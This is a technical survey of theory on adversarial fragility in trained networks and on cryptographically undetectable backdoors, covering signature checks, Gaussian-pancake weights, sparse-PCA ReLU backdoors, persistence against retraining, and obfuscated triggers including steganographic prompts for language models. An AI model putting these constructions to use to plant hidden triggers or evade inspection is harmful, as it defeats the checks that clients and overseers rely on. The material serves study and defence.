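Many different weights can fit the same training examples, and gradient training tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. Once the network labels every example correctly, gradient flow keeps lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so only their relative sizes converge. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky that describes this limit. Under gradient flow, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point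 of the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared weights while keeping yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one.

In a linear classifier, small weights help robustness, because minimizing them maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. In a ReLU network, small weights and robustness can conflict. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with d training examples, each with the value √d in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. With d = 10,000, each example has a single nonzero entry of 100. Half of the examples are labeled +1 and half −1.

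A robust network has one neuron for each example, with a weight of 0.02 on that example's coordinate and a bias of −1. The neuron computes 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 on its own example and −1 on all the others, so only one neuron is active at a time. No change shorter than 50 can switch that neuron off or switch another one on.

A second network, with each weight halved to 0.01 and no biases, gives the same outputs on the training examples. But each neuron now receives an input of exactly 0 on every example except its own, so any increase activates it. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class in an example labeled +1 makes each of the corresponding neurons contribute −0.0004. Together they contribute −2, which moves the output from 1 to −1. This change has length 2.8, compared with 50 for the robust network.

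Vardi and colleagues proved that every KKT point is fragile in this way when the m training examples have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Specifically, if p is the largest absolute inner product between any two examples, the theorem requires m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). This allows about d/3 examples if they are exactly orthogonal, but only about √d/log d if they are random. When both labels are reasonably common, a single vector of length about √(d/m), added to or subtracted from each training example depending on its label, reverses the network's answer on all of them.

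Practical training sets are often much larger than the theorem allows, and robustness on new inputs matters more than robustness on training examples. In experiments with random inputs of 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues exceeded the theorem's limit, using up to d^1.5 training examples. A single change far shorter than √d still reversed the answers on at least 92% of those examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely affected the size of the change.

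### Data in clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets by assuming that the data form clusters. There are k cluster centers μ₁, …, μₖ, each of length √d, and each cluster has one of the two labels. An input is a random center plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, at most 1, in every coordinate. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

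- **Near-orthogonality:** if p is the largest inner product between two centers in absolute value, then k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10. This limits the number of clusters, the noise and the overlap between centers.
- **Sample size:** there are at least k(ln d)² training examples, enough to include every cluster with high probability. There is also an upper limit, but it grows faster than any fixed power of d.
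- **Balance:** each label belongs to at least a fixed fraction of the clusters.
- **Successful training:** gradient flow reaches a loss below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the network labels all of them correctly.

With 10,000 coordinates, exactly orthogonal centers and σ = 0.01, these conditions allow up to 26 clusters. Twenty-five clusters require about 2,120 training examples. At σ = 1, the conditions fail even for two clusters, because the theorem applies at that noise level only with far more coordinates.

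Under these conditions, a robust network can again use one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2. With 10,000 coordinates and orthogonal centers, each neuron's pre-activation is 2 at its own center and −2 at the others. Changing which neurons are active at a center therefore requires a perturbation of length at least 50.

A linear classifier can also label these data correctly, using the score (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼ(μⱼ·x), where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. The score is 1 at every positive center and −1 at every negative one. This classifier is less robust because its score depends on all the centers at once. With 25 clusters, an attacker can shift an input by 4 along each center direction, choosing the signs so that every shift lowers the score by 0.04. Together the shifts lower it by 1, enough to bring a positive center to the boundary. The total length of the change is only 4 × √25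 = 20.

Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow produces nonlinear networks with the same weakness. At a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples. Every cluster's total contribution to these sums has the same order of magnitude, so the trained network also responds to all k directions together. A change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) then reverses the network's answer on almost every new input, whereas a robust network withstands changes proportional to √d. The gap widens as the number of clusters grows, however many neurons the network has.

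The harmful direction is Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, which depends on the data but not on the network's weights or the input under attack. The same perturbation therefore works on nearly all inputs and on every two-layer network that gradient flow could produce from such data. This matches, at least qualitatively, the universal perturbations and the transfer between networks found in experiments, and it requires no shared secret.

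### When training does find a robust network

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Averaging* that each neuron's weights come to resemble an average of the cluster centers in its class. Their analysis covers ordinary gradient descent with small initial weights and exactly orthogonal clusters, over a finite training time rather than in the limit. The changes that the resulting network withstands are about √k times smaller than those the most robust network can withstand.

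The same kind of training can find a robust network if the labels are more detailed. Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained to predict each input's cluster, rather than just its class, learns the cluster centers separately. Merging its predictions into the original two classes gives a classifier whose robustness is optimal up to a constant factor.

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024), Min and Vidal keep the two labels but change the neurons. They trace the problem to the early phase of training, when the weights are small and each neuron mostly changes direction. With ReLU, every training example that activates a neuron pulls on it equally, so the neuron turns toward the average of its class. Min and Vidal multiply the neuron's output by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between its weights and the input, which multiplies each example's pull by the same factor.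 If p = 3 and two examples have cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with the neuron, the closer one pulls four times as hard. The neuron therefore tends to turn toward a single cluster center.

The 2024 paper proves part of this account but only conjectures the outcome of training. Min and Vidal (2025) proved that conjecture for p > 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*. If the cluster centers are orthogonal and have length 1, any two are √2 apart, so no classifier can reliably withstand changes of size √2/2, or about 0.71. Gradient flow brings the modified network close to this limit without training on adversarial examples. A network of averaging neurons fails at changes of about 1/√k, which is 0.2 for k = 25 clusters.

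The proof requires tight clusters, small initial weights and, for every cluster, at least one neuron that starts out clearly closest to it. Random initial weights do not meet the last condition in high dimensions, but experiments that started from random weights still reached the robust solution. In a test with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the modified network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, but a ReLU network was not. Adding layers or switching to another standard activation function did not fix this.

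The benefit extended to some real images. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and networks with higher values of p were more robust. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theorem does not fully explain the improvement.

These results show that more detailed labels or different neurons are enough for efficient training to find a robust network on clustered data. The fragility there therefore does not come from a lack of efficient algorithms, as it does in the artificial learning tasks. But Min and Vidal used their knowledge of the data's structure to choose the neurons, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

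Even when training converges to a robust network, it can take far too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust decision threshold is 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all initial weights the threshold's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. The threshold is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, while its denominator grows with the weights. The weights grow only logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

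Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, so a distance reached after 1,000 steps is halved after a million steps and halved again after a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they proved the rate only for this tiny network.

Slow convergence also weakens the case that training causes fragility. The theorems by Vardi and colleagues and by Frei and colleagues describe the limit of training, but practical training stops long before that limit. To get close to it in their experiments, Vardi and colleagues steadily raised the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Li and colleagues' result avoids this objection because it holds after a finite time, but it requires exactly orthogonal clusters.

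### Finding the perturbations, and the gap to deployed networks

Concentration of measure proves that errors are nearby but gives no way to find them, and finding them could in principle be computationally hard. Most of the other proofs do give a method, and it is easy to carry out. For many random networks, a single gradient step is enough.

For clustered data, an attacker can find the harmful direction without access to the network. Multiplying each labeled example by its label, +1 or −1, and averaging the results gives approximately (1/k) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ, which points in that direction. Anyone with similar data can compute this average, so the weakness is not cryptographically hidden. However, a planted backdoor can work with much smaller changes to the input than this attack uses.

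The networks in the training theorems are far simpler than deployed ones. They have two layers and sort inputs into two classes. The theorem about KKT points also requires that scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, do not generally have this property. Modern image classifiers and transformers use such connections, and Vardi wrote in 2022 that the implicit bias of these networks was not well understood.

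The data are just as unlike real photographs. Color values are never negative, so any two photographs have a large inner product unless one first subtracts an average image, as Min and Vidal did with the digits. Fragility also depends on the number of clusters, k, because an averaging network fails at a change of 1/√k of the input's length. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per color value allows a change of about 6% of an image's length, if a typical color value is half of the maximum. For the network to fail within that limit, the data would need about 250 nearly orthogonal clusters. With one cluster for each of the ten classes, the network would fail at 32%, which is not a small change.

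Photographs might contain hundreds of weak patterns that act as cluster centers. This would fit Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations alone, but no theorem yet connects the two.

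## How a backdoor is hidden behind a cryptographic problem

Anyone with similar data can compute the direction that fools a network trained on clusters, so a saboteur who wants to be the only one able to exploit a network needs a weakness that nobody else can find. Cryptography can hide one because it provides things that exist but can't be found without a secret. For example, every message has a valid digital signature, but nobody can produce one without the secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors from signatures and from hidden patterns in random numbers, and later work combined signatures with a way of scrambling programs.

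### What a backdoor has to achieve

The formal definition fixes a way of measuring distance, a limit γ, and a set S of inputs on which the backdoor must work. With labels +1 and −1, the backdoored classifier h̃ and the key bk must satisfy two conditions for every x in S:

‖x − Activate(x; bk)‖ ≤ γ and h̃(Activate(x; bk)) = −h̃(x).

Backdoor and Activate must both run in polynomial time. If the network outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a label, the key holder also picks a target, +1 or −1, and Activate must bring the output close to that target.

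Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient inspector flags backdoored networks at the same rate as networks from the honest training procedure, Train, up to a negligible difference. For example, an inspector that flags 3% of the honest networks must flag almost exactly 3% of the backdoored ones. Negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, where n is a security parameter that works like the length of a cryptographic key. The rates must match this closely for every distribution of training data.

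Whether a backdoor is undetectable therefore depends on Train, because the same backdoor can be undetectable among the networks that one training procedure produces but easy to detect among those that another produces.

Non-replicability is also defined by comparison, because a classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. Suppose an attacker can ask the key holder to activate as many inputs as they like, then tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite labels. Reusing an activated input from the key holder does not count as success. The backdoor is non-replicable if some efficient attacker who never saw an activated input would succeed almost as often.

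### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The saboteur divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a random pattern of n bits. The network checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates. If all n results match the pattern, the network outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate. Otherwise, it outputs the original classifier's answer. An ordinary input matches a random pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by reversing at most one sign per group, and can set the answer with one more change, to the reserved coordinate.

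This backdoor is easy to steal. The pattern is written into the network, and anyone who obtains an activated input can work it out from the groups. Replacing the pattern with a digital signature solves both problems. The saboteur treats an input of zeros and ones as three parts: a long part w, a single bit y, and n bits σ that have room for a signature. The backdoored classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

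The network contains only the public key, and the secret key is the backdoor key. To activate an input, the key holder sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature over σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, however long the input is. With a 512-bit signature and a million-bit input, that is at most 513 bits, or about 0.05% of the input.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable because detecting it would require forging a signature. The classifiers h and h̃ agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so an inspector who can only submit inputs can't tell them apart without submitting one that contains a forged signature. Someone could find that forgery by checking each of the inspector's queries against the public key, so any successful inspector could be used to forge signatures. Since no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, no efficient inspector can detect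 the backdoor through queries alone.

Even someone who reads every weight of h̃ cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from h, because a signature scheme stays secure when the public key is known. The backdoored classifier also has practically the same accuracy as the original, since ordinary data almost never contain valid signatures.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing activated inputs gives an attacker no real help in finding new adversarial pairs. Suppose an attacker has collected many activated inputs and produces a new adversarial pair. The new input cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. (The scheme must be "strongly" unforgeable, so that the attacker cannot produce even a second signature on an already signed message.) The pair must therefore exploit some ordinary weakness of h. An attacker without any activated inputs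 could also have found that weakness by replacing the network's public key with their own, signing practice inputs with the matching secret key, and running the first attacker's method on those inputs.

Only someone with the secret key can exploit the signature check, but an inspector with the weights can notice it because image and loan classifiers don't need such a computation. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that the inspector can examine the verification circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the circuit less conspicuous with a lattice-based signature that a network can verify in four layers of threshold and sine units. They think the result looks more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

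The same mechanism has legitimate uses. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached signature checks to image classifiers as an attack, but also to let owners prove that a model is theirs or limit correct predictions to authorized users.

### A secret direction in the random weights

A backdoor that withstands inspection of the weights has to be hidden in something that honest networks also contain. Random numbers are a good candidate, because nobody expects them to mean anything. Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

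h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The method draws each coordinate of each vector gᵢ from the standard normal distribution and each phase bᵢ uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. It then trains only the output weights wᵢ, and can use any training method for linear classifiers, including those designed for robustness.

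The saboteur runs this method faithfully on the correct data and changes only how the vectors gᵢ are drawn. They pick a secret vector s and draw each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer, such as −3.5, 0.5 or 12.5. In every direction perpendicular to s, the vectors are normally distributed, as usual. The vectors therefore lie in thin, evenly spaced parallel layers, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes".

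The backdoor key is s itself, and Activate returns x + s. Suppose that ⟨g, s⟩ = k + ½ + β for one of the vectors, where k is a whole number and β is a tiny error. Then

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + β) + 2πk + π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + β)).

Adding 2πk to the angle makes a whole number of complete turns, which leaves the cosine unchanged. Adding the remaining π makes half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. If the errors were exactly zero, every feature would change sign, so the weighted sum and the answer would too. This works for any output weights, so the saboteur does not need to know in advance what the network will learn.

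The errors change the sum slightly. Each feature is off by at most 2π|β|, so with m features and an output weight vector of length 1, the sum is off by at most 2π|β|√m. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the sum is not extremely close to zero for valid inputs, and they make the layers thin enough that the error is smaller than that distance from zero. The assumption excludes only inputs right beside the decision boundary, and standard attacks can already push those across it.

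The key s can be sparse, meaning that most of its coordinates are zero. For any constant c, there is a version in which s has d^(1/c) nonzero coordinates and length 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the number of input coordinates. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, activating the backdoor changes 100 coordinates, and the overall change has length 20. The inner products ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ then have a standard deviation of about 20, so most of the weight vectors lie in about 80 layers spaced 1/20 apart. The undetectability proof does not address whether someone without the key could do equally well with an ordinary attack.

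Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which the inner products are close to whole numbers instead of half-integers. Adding s then shifts every cosine by almost a whole number of turns and leaves all the features almost unchanged, so x and x + s form a colliding pair. The half-integer version also produces such pairs, because adding s twice reverses every sign twice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) uses colliding pairs to build a newer backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly detect.

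### How a detector would solve a lattice problem

The proof that nobody can efficiently detect the secret direction starts by supposing that somebody can. Imagine a person who receives a list of vectors and has to decide whether they are standard normal or Gaussian pancakes with an unknown secret. This person could use the supposed detector as follows:

1. Make the vectors the first layer of a cosine network.
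2. Draw the phases and train the output weights exactly as the honest method does.
3. Give the finished network to the detector.

The resulting network is honest if the vectors are standard normal and backdoored if they come from the pancake distribution, so the detector's output shows which distribution produced the vectors. None of the three steps requires the secret. The argument also covers an inspector who has the training data and all the random numbers, because the person in the example has them too.

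It remains to show that pancakes are hard to recognize, and this is where continuous learning with errors (CLWE) comes in. In this problem, the solver receives many pairs (y, z). Each y is a standard normal vector with k coordinates, and

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret vector of length 1, γ is a scale of at least 2√k, and e is a little random noise. "Mod 1" means that only the fractional part remains, so 7.43 becomes 0.43. The task is to tell these pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y.

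Keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ leaves vectors y for which γ⟨y, u⟩ is close to a half-integer. These are Gaussian pancakes with the secret γu. To make the secret sparse, one chooses k random positions in a longer vector, places the coordinates of y there, and fills the other positions with fresh normal numbers. This step turns standard normal vectors into longer standard normal vectors and pancakes into pancakes with a sparse secret, so a detector for the sparse version would also work for the original.

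Sparseness weakens the protection because the difficulty of the lattice problem depends on k, the number of nonzero coordinates in the key, instead of the full input length. In the example with 10,000 input coordinates, the key has 100 nonzero coordinates, so the proof relies on lattice problems in 100 dimensions being hard, but existing software can solve them. The example shows the geometry of the backdoor, but a secure version would have to be much larger. For a given input length, a smaller change to the input makes the lattice problem smaller and the protection weaker.

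The last step is a theorem, published by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang in 2021, that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two standard lattice problems. One is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below a given length or much longer. The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are all fairly short. "Much longer" and "fairly short" allow a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is hard for quantum computers.

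The theorem rests on the worst-case hardness of a problem on arbitrary lattices, not only structured ones. A detector that worked on typical backdoored networks would therefore yield an algorithm that solves the problem for every lattice of the relevant dimension, including the hardest.

Other evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect does not depend on lattices. Many methods for finding backdoors look for unusual averages, variances or correlations. Along the secret direction, the pancakes follow a bell curve cut into many thin slices, so their average and variance are almost the same as those of uncut normal vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that a broad class of algorithms, which use only estimated averages of this kind, need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. Only the lattice assumption rules out success by an algorithm outside this class.

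The secret is hidden only from inspectors with limited computing power. An inspector with unlimited time could find it by trying every direction until all the inner products came out near half-integers. An unmodified network almost certainly has no such direction. If "near" means within 0.01, a standard normal vector qualifies for a given direction with probability about 2%, and 10,000 independent vectors all qualify with probability 0.02 to the power 10,000. There are too few possible sparse directions to offset so small a probability.

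Honestly trained cosine networks lack this kind of hidden weakness, but it is computationally hard to confirm that any given network lacks it. The construction therefore does not directly explain why unmodified networks are fragile.

### One activated input gives the key away

Anyone who has both an input and its activated version can subtract one from the other to obtain s. In the bank example, a single customer who paid for the "profile-cleaning" service would learn how to get every other application approved. The customer could also prove to the bank that someone had tampered with the network, by showing that all the weight vectors have nearly half-integer inner products with s. The signature backdoor does not leak this way, because each signature is valid only for its own input.

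Using the signature backdoor doesn't reveal its key, but the backdoor is visible in the weights. The pancake construction hides the backdoor even from someone who inspects the weights, but the first use reveals the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

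Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons. In the honest network, the weight vectors gᵢ are again standard normal and stay fixed. The network averages ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all neurons and answers +1 if the average exceeds a threshold τ, chosen from the data during training.

In the backdoored network, the weight vectors have slightly more variance in one secret direction ν (1 + θ) than in every perpendicular direction (1). The vector ν has length 1 and few nonzero coordinates. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding λν to an input, which makes the neurons' inputs vary more widely. Because a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for negative values and passes on positive ones, the average output then rises above the threshold. This backdoor can only change the network's output from −1 to +1.

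Principal component analysis (PCA) is used to find a direction of unusually high variance, and sparse PCA is the task of finding one with few nonzero coordinates. Here the secret direction has fewer than √d nonzero coordinates, and the number of neurons is proportional to d. Brennan and Bresler showed that, at these sizes, recognizing the secret direction is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. That problem starts with a random graph of n points, in which each pair is connected with probability ½. The task is to tell whether someone has added a clique (a group of points that are all connected to one another) with far fewer than √n points.

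Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. But a random graph of this kind rarely has a natural clique much larger than 2 log₂ n points, so a solver can test every group of about 3 log₂ n points. That takes quasi-polynomial time, much less than the exponential time that the best known attacks need for the lattice problems behind CLWE. The ReLU backdoor therefore has a weaker foundation than the cosine one.

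The construction also gives the key holder less exclusive power than it seems to. For an input of length 1, the neurons' average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 3, activating the backdoor raises the average to about 1.74. But adding a vector of length 3 in almost any other direction lengthens the input and raises the average to about 1.26, even in an honest network. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a threshold of at most about 1, which this change exceeds without the key. The construction is better evidence that a pattern can be hidden in ReLU weights than that the pattern gives its owner special control.

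Both white-box constructions have only one hidden layer and need a first layer that stays random. Later work has tried to plant similar patterns in modern trained networks, but without a proof of undetectability. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) takes the planted direction from the trained network's own decision boundary instead of choosing it at random. An inspector may be able to estimate such a direction, so the original proofs no longer apply. The paper only conjectures that, with suitable settings, no practical test can usefully detect the backdoor even if the inspector knows the direction.

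### Surviving further training

A client who distrusts a network might train it a little more to try to remove any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss with respect to all the weights is zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so it leaves a persistent network unchanged.

The signature check usually survives further training without any special effort. The client cannot produce valid signatures, so the check rejects every input in the client's data. If the check ends in a threshold or ReLU unit, its output stays at zero when any of its weights changes slightly. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training changes the rest of the network and leaves the check intact.

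Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that any network can be made persistent as a whole, for every loss function. The proof uses perceptrons, which are units that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise:

1. Put three identical copies of the network side by side, all reading the same input.
2. Add a final unit that outputs the majority of their three answers.
3. Consider a change to a single weight in one copy. It can alter that copy's answer, but the other two still agree, so the majority stays the same.
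4. Consider a change to a single weight in the final unit. The three copies always agree before any change, so the unit receives either three zeros or three ones, and a moderate change to one of its weights does not affect the result.

The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so every entry is zero. The new network computes the same function as the old one but is about three times as large and has one more layer.

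The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because gradient descent hardly works on perceptrons anyway. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on an output that can only be 0 or 1. Three identical copies are also easy to spot in the weights, and a client would have good reason to be suspicious if training changed nothing. The theorem shows that a saboteur can defeat this one remedy, but not that they can do so unnoticed.

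In 2022, it was not known whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors would survive further training. The honest methods never train the first layer, so the theorems do not cover what happens if a client does. Further training could move the weight vectors off their layers, and the key would then stop reversing the features. Most practical networks start from random weights and train all of them, so the strongest undetectability proof of 2022 does not cover ordinary practice.

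### Hiding the signature check by obfuscation

Program obfuscation is another way to hide a signature check from someone who reads the weights. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same results but is very hard to understand. The form cryptographers can build from well-studied assumptions is indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

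This guarantee does not apply directly to the signature backdoor, because the original and backdoored classifiers give different outputs on signed inputs and so are not the same function. Goldwasser and colleagues noted this obstacle in 2022. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues overcame it with a pseudorandom generator in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024).

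The construction assumes that an honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The saboteur does the same but inserts a trigger before the obfuscation. The trigger contains a string r, which a generator G computed from a secret seed. It activates only if the least significant digits of the input contain both a seed that G turns into r and a valid signature of the rest of the input.

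The proof that nobody can detect the trigger replaces the backdoored program with the honest one in stages:

1. Start with the backdoored program, in which r is the generator's output on a secret seed, say 200 bits computed from 100.
2. Replace r with 200 truly random bits. No efficient algorithm can notice, because the generator's output is indistinguishable from random bits.
3. Very few strings of 200 bits come from any seed, so a random r almost certainly has none. No input can then set off the trigger, and the program computes exactly the same function as the honest one.
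4. Replace this program with the honest one, padded to the same size. No efficient algorithm can notice, because the obfuscator hides the difference between programs that compute the same function.

If no stage is noticeable, the whole replacement is not noticeable either. The argument depends on the intermediate program, which contains a trigger that can never activate.

With the seed alone, the trigger would be undetectable but the same for every input, so one activated input would reveal it. The signature prevents this. With both, the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, for networks of any depth and any initial training method.

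Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models, where a prompt has no least significant digits to alter. They assume that a secret message can be hidden in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, a technique called steganography. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. When the hidden message contains the right seed, a second, malicious model produces the output. This version omits the signature because a prompt does not divide neatly into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature. Without the signature, the backdoor is replicable.

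The main objection, raised by Bogdanov and colleagues, is that even the honest networks must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived and far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues had already argued that a company may have good reasons to obfuscate a model it releases, such as protecting its design and training data. The motive is plausible, but it does not make indistinguishability obfuscation practical. As long as developers do not release networks in this form, an inspector would be suspicious of any such network, whether or not it had a backdoor.

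A simpler example shows that undetectability depends heavily on the choice of honest procedure. Suppose the honest developer always adds a signature check to the network, using a freshly generated pair of keys, and then throws the secret key away. A saboteur who does the same but keeps the secret key produces networks with exactly the same distribution, so no one could tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor would be perfectly undetectable and non-replicable without obfuscation. But nobody trains networks this way, so the result would not apply to the networks people use.

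The cosine construction is less open to this objection, because people used random Fourier features for years before anyone thought of hiding a backdoor in them. The obfuscation result covers every training method, but it requires a step that makes the finished network unrecognizable. Neither theorem covers a deep network trained entirely by gradient descent and released unmodified.

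## Whether the key gives more power than an ordinary attack

A backdoor key is valuable only if it lets its owner do something other attackers cannot, and the undetectability proofs do not show that it does.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that their backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples in four ways:

1. A saboteur can plant a backdoor even if the honest training procedure never produces a network with adversarial examples.
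2. Anyone might be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, but only the key holder can activate a backdoor.
3. A saboteur can plant a backdoor by manipulating only the random numbers, even if the client verifies that training followed the prescribed procedure.
4. A backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input. For inputs with d coordinates, the planted changes have size about d^ε for some small ε > 0, while natural ones have size about √d.

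The cosine construction supports the claim about random numbers, which is about the saboteur's opportunity to plant a backdoor. The other three claims depend on how well someone without the key can attack the same network.

### Where the figure of √d comes from

The figure of √d comes from concentration of measure, which guarantees that almost every input lies within about √d of an error, whatever the classifier. This is an upper limit on robustness, and many classifiers are far less robust. Random networks, for example, usually change their answer after a move of about 1/√d of the input's length. For an input with 10,000 coordinates and length 100, that move has length 1, while the upper limit is about 100.

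The cosine construction's key is always longer than 2, so it is no shorter than the changes that fool a random network. Any advantage the key has comes from changing few coordinates, while a gradient attack usually changes all of them.

The signature backdoor also changes few coordinates, at most 513 bits out of a million in the earlier example, but this doesn't guarantee an advantage over an ordinary attack either. Suppose a linear classifier reads each bit as +1 or −1 and gives it a weight of +1 or −1. Its score typically has a magnitude of about 1,000, and each well-chosen flip moves it by 2, so anyone who can see the weights can reverse a typical answer with about 500 flips. Adding a signature check to this classifier would give the key holder very little extra power. The key gives a real advantage only if the original classifier withstands changes of that size.

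### The cosine key is weaker than a random move

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key's advantage by backdoor strength, which compares the adversarial inputs the key provides with the best ones an efficient attacker can compute without it. When the goal is to change the input as little as possible, the strength is the length of the keyless attacker's change divided by the length of the key holder's. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage.

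They report that the cosine construction has strength below 1, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. An efficient attacker without the key can therefore do better than the saboteur. The following calculation from the definitions suggests why, though it is not a proof taken from their paper.

Each cosine feature computes cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where g is a random normal vector. Adding δ to the input shifts the angle by 2π⟨g, δ⟩. Since ⟨g, δ⟩ is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖δ‖, the correlation between a feature's old and new values is

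exp(−2π²‖δ‖²).

The correlation between the old and new features is 0.82 for a move of length 0.1, 0.45 for 0.2 and 0.007 for 0.5. At length 1 it is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the new features are practically unrelated to the old ones. The sign of the weighted sum then has a roughly even chance of reversing, unless a few features dominate the sum. An attacker can try random moves of length 1 and check the network's answer after each. If each move has an even chance of reversing the answer, the chance that ten tries all fail is about one in a thousand.

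The formula depends only on the length of the move, so the keyless attacker can put the whole move into one coordinate. In the earlier example with 10,000 input coordinates, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20, while the keyless attacker changes one coordinate by 1. Measured by length, the strength of the backdoor is at most about 1/20.

These random moves must work about equally well on backdoored and honest networks, since otherwise they would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor. Training the output weights with a robust method for linear classifiers does not obviously help either, because such methods protect against small changes to the features, and a move of length 1 replaces nearly all the features.

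The calculation also shows that the key is large for this network, which treats inputs more than about half a unit apart as unrelated. The network can therefore learn only if new inputs lie within a few tenths of a unit of training examples. A key longer than 2 units moves an input far outside the region where the network has learned anything.

The argument about a perfectly robust training algorithm still holds, but the cosine networks are not an example of it, because honestly trained ones already fail under perturbations smaller than the key.

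In the lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 paper, now requires a backdoor to have "power asymmetry", meaning that producing the same effect without the key should be hard. The slides list the existence of white-box undetectable backdoors for classifiers as an open question, again with thanks to Christ and Gunn. The obfuscation-based backdoor does not settle the question for natural training procedures.

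### A vector that the first layer almost erases

In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor whose strength they could prove. The network produces an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar inputs. The key holder can change any input substantially while barely changing its embedding, which produces a colliding pair rather than an ordinary adversarial example.

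The first layer multiplies the input by an m × n matrix A, where m is smaller than n. In an honest network, the entries of A are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and training never changes them. Such matrices are often used to compress data because they approximately preserve the distances between any inputs chosen without looking at the matrix.

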